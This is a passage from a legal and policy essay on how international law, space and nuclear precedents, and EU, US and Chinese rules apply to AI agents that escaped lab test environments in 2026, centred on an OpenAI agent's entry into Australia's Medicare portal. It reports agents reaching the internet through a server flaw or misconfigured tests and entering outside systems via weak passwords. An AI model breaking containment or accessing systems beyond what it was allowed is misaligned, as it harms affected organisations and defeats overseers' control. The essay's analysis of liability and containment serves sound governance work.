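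The IAEA and the OPCW also offered states that joined help with peaceful nuclear energy and peaceful chemistry, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could do likewise. The obvious thing to offer is access to good models. China is already doing this. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Chinese open-weight models are a large part of what it has to share. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta that is asked to police its hackers will want something in return, and the most attractive offer is open-weight models, which are also the hardest to keep from those hackers.

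## What a state owes for the conduct of its companies

If the United States can ask Indonesia to police its hackers, Indonesia can ask what the United States owes it for OpenAI's conduct. This is a question of international law, and Bessent's principle that the creators are liable does not settle it.

A state may be held responsible for a company's conduct if that conduct counts as the state's own, or if the state failed in its own duty to prevent the resulting harm. When a government leaves AI safety to its laboratories, a laboratory's act is unlikely to count as the state's own, but the claim that the state failed to prevent the harm is harder to dismiss.

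### When a company's act counts as the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as law. A state is responsible under the articles when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is also attributable to it. *Attribution* is the legal test of whether an act counts as the act of a state. Four of the articles matter most for AI companies:

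- Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, including those of a province or an American state.
- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison, while they are exercising it.
- Article 8 covers people and companies that act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
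- Article 11 covers conduct that a state afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

A private laboratory that tests its own model on its own computers normally falls under none of them, even if it holds government permits or sells to the government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, set a strict test in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington had financed, armed and trained. The Court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because the United States had not had effective control of the operations in which they took place. By that test, a federal contract alone would not make OpenAI's conduct an act of the United States.

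More rarely, a state becomes responsible for conduct by adopting it after the event. Militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, apparently on their own initiative. Ayatollah Khomeini then approved the occupation and kept it going, and the ICJ held that this had made it an act of Iran. A government would have to do something similar to become responsible for a break-in by a laboratory, for instance by defending it as national policy. Bessent did the opposite when he insisted that OpenAI's management answer for the Hugging Face breach.

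The position changes when the government takes part. If the National Security Agency ran an agent that broke into a foreign ministry, the break-in would be an act of the United States under Article 4. This would hold even if the agent had exceeded its instructions, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they overstep their authority. If a federal agency told a laboratory to attack a particular foreign server as a test, Article 8 would probably apply. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state may also be responsible before it deploys a military system, if it fails to make sure during development or purchase that the system complies with international law.

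Under the rules of attribution, a state is also responsible for what its agents do with somebody else's model. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, an American company's system carried out most of the operation, but if the users acted on the instructions of Chinese officials, the act was China's. Looser sponsorship, such as funding the users and ignoring what they do, might not meet the Nicaragua test.

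So the rules on attribution leave most accidents at AI companies outside any state's responsibility. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, staff of the Partnership on AI, an AI policy non-profit, draw the same conclusion about agents, whose actions "are not directly attributable to a state". They add that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, but an agent may do something nobody foresaw.

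### The duty to prevent harm across borders

A state can be at fault for failing to prevent harm by a private company, even when the company's act is not the state's own. In 1862 a private shipyard in Birkenhead built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government what the ship was for. Papers on the case lay for days at the house of a law officer who had fallen ill, and the ship sailed before the order to stop it arrived. It destroyed dozens of American merchant ships. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva found that Britain had failed to use *due diligence* and ordered it to pay the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

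Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. A state breaches it by failing to take such measures, and harm alone does not prove a breach. The wrongful act is the state's own failure to act, so there is no need to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

The best-known pollution case concerned a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also set rules for how the smelter had to operate in future. Although the company was private, the United States dealt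 with Canada throughout. The precedent is a little weaker than its fame suggests, because Canada had accepted in advance that it would answer for the smelter, and the tribunal relied heavily on American domestic cases.

British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible, although it never established who had laid the mines. It found that Albania must have known of them and had not warned the approaching ships. The court said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. It awarded Britain £843,947, but Albania paid nothing for more than forty years.

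These two cases roughly match the division between internal risks and external threats. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory resembles the fumes from Trail, a harmful by-product of a lawful business. A gang that rents American servers to attack a Brazilian hospital resembles the minelayers. In both situations, the state where the danger arises has to act with care.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had allowed a company to build on the river between them. The ICJ said that due diligence requires a state to adopt good laws, enforce them vigilantly, and supervise both public and private operators. If a project may cause significant damage across a border, the state must also assess its effects beforehand. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly before authorising the mill, and it declared a breach but awarded no compensation.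 It did not find that the mill had polluted the river in breach of Uruguay's duties.

The Court took this reasoning much further in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It advised unanimously that every state has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that the standard of care is stringent because the danger is so grave. A state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one concerns the environment, where governments had already accepted a large body of science and agreed several treaties. Still, the opinion is hard to reconcile with the view that a state may leave a grave cross-border danger to the companies that create it.

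*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on human rights law instead. It argues that the right to life obliges states to protect people, including those in other countries, from threats that private developers create. Its main support is a finding by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that states can be responsible for significant environmental damage abroad from activities in their territory. The paper treats this principle as clearly covering any threat to life, including AI, but that is more contested than it suggests. The United States has never ratified the convention that the court applies, and has long denied that its duties under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights extend beyond its territory. The argument also covers only threats to life, so it does not apply to a break-in at a statistics portal.

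### What a claimant would have to show

A government that wanted to use these precedents against another over AI would have to address what the other state knew, what it could have done, how serious and foreseeable the harm was, and whether the measures it took were reasonable.

Knowledge is often the hardest element to prove. The ICJ inferred Albania's knowledge from its close watch on the strait. The American government keeps no such watch on the machines at OpenAI, and in June 2026 the company itself didn't know that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. A rule that depends on actual knowledge gives governments a reason not to ask. It even gives Washington a reason not to require incident reports, since a report would put it on notice. Courts soften the rule by asking what a state should have known. After the break-in at Hugging Face became public in July 2026, no official could say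 that an escape from a laboratory was unforeseeable.

In 2007 the ICJ considered Serbia's capacity to influence the Bosnian Serb forces that committed the genocide at Srebrenica. It found that the killings were not attributable to Serbia but that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent them. Few governments could influence frontier developers as much as the US government, and Trump has said it has "tremendous" power over them. The United States could hardly plead, as Indonesia could, that it lacked the experts to supervise an AI laboratory.

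The harm must be significant. In a separate set of articles on preventing transboundary harm, the International Law Commission explained in 2001 that this means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster, so a laboratory that announces a 10% chance of extinction, as in Bessent's example on CNBC, would qualify if people believed the estimate. But these articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", such as fumes, floods or radiation, which excludes the theft of a file. An agent that shuts down a hospital's ventilators might qualify, though a lawyer for the home state would reply that only data crossed the border.

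Causation is a further difficulty. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation (whether the harm would have happened without the conduct) from legal causation (whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). In 2007, Bosnia proved that Serbia had not done what it should have, but the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation because it couldn't prove the factual link, that the massacre would otherwise have been averted. A state harmed by an escaped agent would have to show that a federal testing rule, had one existed, would have prevented the escape.

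What counts as reasonable depends on the danger and changes as people learn more about it. The 2001 articles on prevention outline what a state should do: authorise the hazardous activity beforehand, have the risk assessed, consult the countries likely to be harmed, and notify them without delay in an emergency. The articles and *Corfu Channel* together are the best evidence that customary law already requires a state to warn others of a danger it knows about. For AI agents, Just Security suggests testing before and after release, systems that detect failures, limits on what an agent is able to do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

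*Military AI and Common Article 1* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the duty begins even earlier. On its reading, the duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, requires states to take reasonable precautions from the design of a system to its use. The argument covers only armed conflict and doesn't automatically extend to AI labs' work outside it.

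### Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

All of this assumes that due diligence applies to computers as it does to rivers, which governments dispute. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with computers. Some governments think a binding duty exists alongside the norm, while others take the word "voluntary" as evidence that it doesn't.

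The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal scholars and practitioners wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats due diligence as a binding duty. Its sixth rule requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or systems under its control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. A state that knows or should know of such an operation must take all feasible measures to end it. Most of the group rejected any duty to take general preventive measures.

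| Position | Who has published it |
|---|---|
| Due diligence binds states in cyberspace | France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan and the African Union |
| Not convinced that a binding rule has formed | Israel, New Zealand and Britain |

The United States, home to most of the companies in question, has not accepted the duty as binding. China's published position on sovereignty in cyberspace is that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for activities that undermine another state's security or interests. "Interests" could cover a great deal, and China could cite this position against the United States after the next escape.

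The duty requires only reasonable care. That is the reply to the doubters' strongest objection, which is that a government required to prevent every misuse would have to watch all of the vast traffic that crosses American networks every day, greatly reducing privacy. A rule requiring five or six laboratories to monitor their own agents would involve no surveillance of the public.

Even if the doubters accepted the cyber rule, it would fit an escaped agent badly. The UN norm is about "internationally wrongful acts", which only states and a few other bodies can commit, and the Tallinn experts mostly had hostile operations in mind. The rule from Trail is meant for industrial accidents, but the Commission's version covers only physical consequences. Neither rule fits well when an agent breaks into computers by accident. At present the law probably goes no further than Just Security's claim that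 it "arguably" requires care from states that allow agents to be developed on their territory. That claim includes harm from an agent's malfunction as well as misuse.

### How space law makes the state answer

Governments closed a similar gap for satellites before there was much of a private space industry. In the negotiations that led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. Article VI was the compromise. It allows companies to operate in space but makes each state internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. The state must authorise its companies' activities and supervise them continuously, and it is responsible even if it did not instruct the company or know what the company was doing.

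Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable to pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim need not prove carelessness. For damage in orbit, the victim must prove fault. A launching state is any state that launches the object, pays for the launch or provides the territory for it. If there are several, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The victim's government claims through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and no one has to go to court in the launching state first.

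On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada searched for the debris for months with American help. It spent nearly C$14 million and claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union, for only the extra costs of the operation. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the cost, without admitting liability. Canada's claim is the only one a state is known to have brought under the convention, and it concerned a government's own satellite, so nobody has tested the rules on a private one.

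The treaty's effect on private companies is easier to see in national law. A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch a rocket from the United States, and the agency checks the danger to the public and requires insurance. Britain makes its operators reimburse the government for claims, up to a limit. States look closely at what their companies launch because they will have to pay for accidents. Bessent's argument about incentives applies at least as well to governments.

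It is doubtful that states would accept the same for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks for principles to borrow from nuclear, vaccine, financial and environmental schemes, including strict liability and shared funds, and finds that an AI arms race works against the collective action they need. Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, since the superpowers agreed the space rules during their race to the Moon. It helped that launches were few, that each side could see the other's, and that neither expected to pay often. By October 2026 OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, and a government asked to accept absolute liability for such cases would want to know how many more to expect.

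It would also be harder to say which state had "launched" an agent. OpenAI is an American company, but it could run an agent in a data centre in Norway for a customer in Brazil. A rule copied from the Liability Convention might make all three states liable. Australia could be liable too once the data centre OpenAI is helping to build near Sydney is running, because an agent that broke into a New Zealand ministry from there would have been launched from Australian territory.

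### What the Council of Europe asks about private firms

The treaty that comes closest to covering this subject is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, under President Biden, signed on the first day, along with Britain, Israel and the European Union. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private firms, each state must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it will do.

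That choice was a concession to governments, including the American one, that didn't want the convention to bind companies directly. Under it, the United States could rely on something close to Bessent's approach if it could show that liability and voluntary reviews address the risks, but it could not do nothing.

The convention would have covered little or none of the Medicare breach anyway. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agent was an internal model and, as far as anyone has found, took no personal data. The convention also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. By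 the end of 2025 too few had done so, and the United States had signed but not ratified.

### The Medicare breach under each rule

The breach is not attributable to the United States. When a journalist asked Albanese whether a state was behind it, he had already said that the agent was doing research for OpenAI (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI is not an organ of the United States and was not exercising public power. Nobody has suggested that the US government ordered the research, and the government has not adopted the result.

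A claim for lack of due diligence would be stronger but would probably fail. Australia would have the most difficulty showing enough harm. The agent wrote to the server as well as reading from it, but Information Age reports from OpenAI's email that the agent only created a small test file and read it back. Albanese himself called the direct implications minor in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and the United States could quote him. The harm falls short of the "serious" consequences required by Trail and Tallinn, and it is doubtful that it even counts as "significant". Nothing published shows that any American official knew of the breach before Australia did.

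Australia would have a stronger argument about the measures the United States had taken. The US federal government had no rule requiring a laboratory to contain its agents or report their escape, and the *Pulp Mills* judges expected both rules and enforcement. The United States could point to California's SB 53, because a federal country may rely on the laws of its constituent states, but that law did not cover this breach. Australia would still have to overcome its own published position from 2017, under which a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to stop it. The United States was not aware of OpenAI's act, which was arguably not internationally wrongful.

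None of this would matter under a rule modelled on space law, because the United States would be responsible for OpenAI's research as a national activity and would have had to authorise and supervise it. How much it would have to pay is less clear, because the Liability Convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and a list of file names is hard to call property. Australia's costs, like Canada's, were chiefly for finding out what had happened and cleaning up. The Soviet Union paid part of Canada's costs without conceding that it had to. In Australia's case, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation, and the government moved the portal's data to a safer site.

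The same rules give different results for other cases.

| Case | Is it the home state's act? | Did the home state fail in its duty of care? | Would it pay under a space-style rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, June 2026 | No | Probably not | Perhaps the clean-up costs |
| The same breach by an agent that an American agency runs (constructed) | Yes | Australia would not need to prove it | Perhaps the clean-up costs |
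| An agent escapes from an American laboratory in 2027 and closes a hospital in Shanghai (constructed) | No | Arguable, and more so if Washington had ignored earlier escapes | Yes, for deaths, injuries and damage |
| A gang uses an altered Chinese open-weight model against a Brazilian water company (constructed) | No | Only if China knew of the danger and could have stopped it | Depends on whether publishing counts as launching |

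A policy of leaving internal risks to the laboratories would be hardest to defend in the Shanghai case. China could show that American officials had known since July 2026 what such agents can do and had kept safety reviews voluntary. It could use that evidence even without winning in court.

### What Australia claimed, and from whom

Australia took its complaint to OpenAI. On 24 September Albanese said he had told Sam Altman of the country's "extreme concern" and his own disappointment at the late notice. He set up a taskforce under his department, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI, and sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Reports of that announcement and the 10 November one mention no claim against the United States and no demand for compensation from anyone.

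Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026) reports that OpenAI nonetheless promised technical help and money from a global fund to protect critical infrastructure. It also promised a working group with local experts, which would recommend by the end of 2026 how developers should deal with the Australian government. The offer looks like reparation, except that the company chose its form and amount.

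The criminal law was not much use. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, thought the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions. Seven weeks later it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report. Offences of this kind generally require that somebody intended to gain access without permission, and here nobody did. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, an Australian report carried by the aggregator, says that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences.

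The government plans to change the law. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of the taskforce's rapid review but kept the report secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. HeadTopics reports that companies that meet the planned reporting duty on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would make them less tempted to keep quiet. Jason Kwon of OpenAI had already told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times. The planned regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models by Australia's AI Safety Institute.

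The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence since 2024 for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials. Tony Burke, the Minister for Cybersecurity, said the proposed offence was meant to stop anyone from arguing that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The duty is nearly the same as due diligence, but the company would owe it directly to Australia under Australian criminal law. If Parliament enacts the offence, Australia will not have to prove what the US government knew or settle whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace. So far, the Australian government has only agreed to consider options.

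Albanese has not explained why he left the American government out of it. Likely reasons include the weak legal case, the small harm and the United States' position as Australia's most important ally. There was also no obvious court to hear the case, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. When Foreign Minister Penny Wong set out Australia's foreign policy on 24 November, she treated AI as a security problem, but the danger she described was interference by foreign states. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) draws its own connection between her statement and the Medicare breach.

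Pursuing the company fits Bessent's division of labour well, and may be enough with OpenAI. But the new standards will apply to frontier developers that want to operate in Australia, and the government's leverage over them comes mainly from that wish. A laboratory with no customers, staff or data centre in the country could ignore an Australian fine. Australia would then have to turn to the laboratory's own government, which under current law could defend itself by saying it had known nothing about the laboratory's conduct.

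## What developers must do to prevent harm

A government that licenses and inspects a company can hardly claim not to know what the company does. States regulate civil nuclear power this way. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) gives companies the main responsibility for safety, much as Bessent would for AI, but it also gives the state many duties.

### Prime responsibility in nuclear law

Article 9 requires each state to ensure that "prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation" rests with the licence holder, normally the company whose engineers are in the control room. But the same article tells the state to make sure that the company meets its responsibility, and the preamble places responsibility for nuclear safety on the state with jurisdiction over the plant. Other articles give the state specific jobs:

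- It must make safety rules, issue licences, inspect plants and be able to suspend or revoke a licence. Nobody may run a plant without one (Article 7).
- It must have a regulator with enough authority, money and expertise, and keep it separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy (Article 8).
- It must ensure that safety assessments take place before construction and throughout the plant's life, under the regulator's authority (Article 14).
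- It must report on all this to the other member states, which can question it at meetings no more than three years apart (Articles 5, 20 and 21).

"Prime" therefore means that the company must act first, and the state steps in if it fails. American practice already worked this way before the Convention. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. There had been no accident, but the company was responsible for keeping its operators awake and had failed to do so.

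The Convention is weaker than this example suggests, because it has no penalties and relies on states to embarrass one another into improving. Japan was a member when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. Article 8 requires an effective separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it, but Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted it. A Japanese parliamentary commission later called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator.

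The federal government's AI policy matches the part of Article 9 that concerns the company, but little of the rest. Nuclear law forbids running a plant without a licence. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up reviews of new models, but *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing in the section on reviews authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

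Washington also has not separated AI safety from AI promotion. Bessent's Treasury helps run the model reviews while he argues for keeping the lead over China. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, meant to ensure that America continues to lead the world. Trump has also asked it to report on AI's risks within 120 days of 4 October. The force is a co-ordinating group, not a regulator, but no federal body has the job of regulating AI.

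### Before and during training

An AI model can do damage while its developer is still training it. Developers increasingly train models by letting them act through trial and error, using software tools and sometimes the internet. An assessment done only after training comes too late to prevent that damage.

The EU has the most demanding rules for this stage. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it from attack. To do this under the code of practice, the developer considers at least four dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and decides in advance how much risk it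 will accept. It continues developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable.

A signatory has in effect promised to stop if the danger becomes too great. However, the company sets that threshold itself, and the EU's AI Office would have to show that the threshold was unreasonable or that the company had crossed it.

California's SB 53 leaves more decisions to the company. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to it, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027. Both states can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but the company largely decides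 how strict those rules are.

### Securing the weights

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate security for the model and for the buildings and machines that hold it. Under the code of practice, a company must say which attackers its defences are meant to withstand, and these must include non-state groups and its own employees. SB 53 requires the company to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights.

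None of these rules provides for routine official tests of developers' security. That is a serious gap, because the theft of a copy of a model can go unnoticed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear power stations about every three years to see whether the guards can stop them. This method would work well for AI laboratories too. A government could hire hackers to try to steal a decoy file, and require the laboratory to fix its security if they succeeded.

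### Limits on testing and internal use

Most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before developers had released the models involved, and some had ordinary causes. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report, explains that OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords and pages that required no password.

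European law may not cover such tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that specialists therefore think the Act does not apply to the summer's incidents. A Commission official disagreed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test itself, but that the Act becomes applicable if the model escapes and affects the EU market.

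On that reading, the law would apply only once containment had failed. The prospect of a penalty would still give companies a reason to improve containment, but officials could not inspect it beforehand. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a different argument from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The duty would then apply before an escape, and the companies would probably challenge that interpretation in court.

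China has a similar gap. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months or on another agreed schedule. But a breach like Medicare's would fall far below the law's threshold for catastrophe.

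The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September sets out developers' duty most plainly. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise covers what went wrong in the summer, but the accord gives nobody the power to enforce it.

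Companies test for dangerous abilities so they can find them before release. Lawmakers have reason to be careful, because a rule that made these tests slow or legally risky could lead companies to run fewer of them. The law could avoid this by regulating how tests are contained and letting companies choose which tests to run. It could require a network with no outside connection, software that monitors the agents as they work, and a person on duty who can stop the run. Live monitoring would probably help most, since OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach.

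### Outside evaluation and audits

Outside evaluators test what a model does, while outside auditors examine whether the company follows its own procedures. A company may measure a model's hacking skill accurately but run the test on a badly isolated network, as in Anthropic's case.

The EU requires outside evaluation in most cases. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that it was an obligation, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The code of practice allows exceptions, for example if the model is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed.

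Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. In the White House accord, the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a signatory could apparently choose which kind of check to use. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

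An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and after Enron collapsed Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. California is trying something similar for AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. By late October 2026, Crowell & Moring reported that California had new laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. These laws may increase trust in auditors, but may do less to relieve the shortage of people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that make them.

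Evaluators who work inside the company can see more than visitors. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having such embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The nearest nuclear equivalent is the resident inspector, at least two of whom the American regulator keeps at every nuclear power station. The operator can't remove these inspectors, but an AI company can remove embedded evaluators unless a law or contract prevents it. METR's six-day visit to OpenAI was useful, but it took place after the Hugging Face breach and at OpenAI's discretion.

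The federal government has its own reviews under the June order. A developer may ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified test of cyber skills. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts how the White House cancelled the signing of a nearly identical order in May after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against it overnight.

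The administration finalised the arrangements in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The reviews could catch a model that is unusually good at breaking into banks. But the order sets no test for biological weapons or loss of control, and the 30 days are tied to a release date, which a model kept for a company's own use would not have.

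### Release and monitoring afterwards

China's rules are the closest to a licensing system of those discussed here. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly concerns what the model writes. The technical standard behind it lists 31 risks, beginning with threats to "core socialist values", but not the risk of an agent escaping its test environment. China therefore has a system for approving models in advance, but uses it mainly for censorship and consumer protection.

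A company may release a model in Europe without permission, but under the code of practice it must first send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. The Commission can also act after release. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a real threat to a company that sells access through a website, but it would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or stop an American laboratory from using an unreleased model in San Francisco.

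New York's legislators first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties modelled on California's, so no American statute currently bars a frontier developer from releasing a model because it is too dangerous.

The EU requires companies to keep monitoring how their models behave after release. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. The effectiveness of the monitoring duty therefore depends on the company's records, and when a model's weights are published, the company can monitor little beyond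 what users choose to report.

### Who can enforce these duties

| Duty | Source | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, test and secure the model | EU AI Act; the code of practice is one way to comply | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model or its withdrawal |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it, including for internal use | California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
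| Much the same, from January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
| Have a yearly independent audit | Illinois' SB 315 | An outside auditor | Enforceable as state law |
| Pass a security assessment and register before public launch | China's interim measures | The cyberspace regulator | Orders to correct or suspend the service; fines under other laws |
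| Give the government early access to models with strong cyber skills | Executive Order 14409 | The National Security Agency and others | None: voluntary |
| Keep internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | White House accord | An auditor that the company chooses | None in the accord |
| Keep to its own safety policy | The company | The company | None, unless another law makes the policy binding |

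The American fines are small. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its old records for incidents, so the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 would have paid for about two days of the search. A European fine could be much larger. At 3% of yearly sales, it would be $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year.

The EU has yet to impose one. Its power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, with extra questions for developers whose models carry systemic risk. More than 30 companies received requests, some of them Chinese, according to an October report by the Arabic news site Arab48. The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes in October and sent them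 further questions on 6 November. By early December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

Lawyers question how far the powers reach, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the incidents have made the issue more urgent. The absence of fines after four months means little, because European investigations of technology companies commonly take years. But a model can be trained and retired in less time.

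The voluntary promises may carry some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could act against a signatory that advertised audits it never conducted. The companies also wrote that they would carry out the controls whether or not the law required them, and that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. For now the accord's value depends on whether the companies would do these things anyway.

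### Have the companies stopped when they should?

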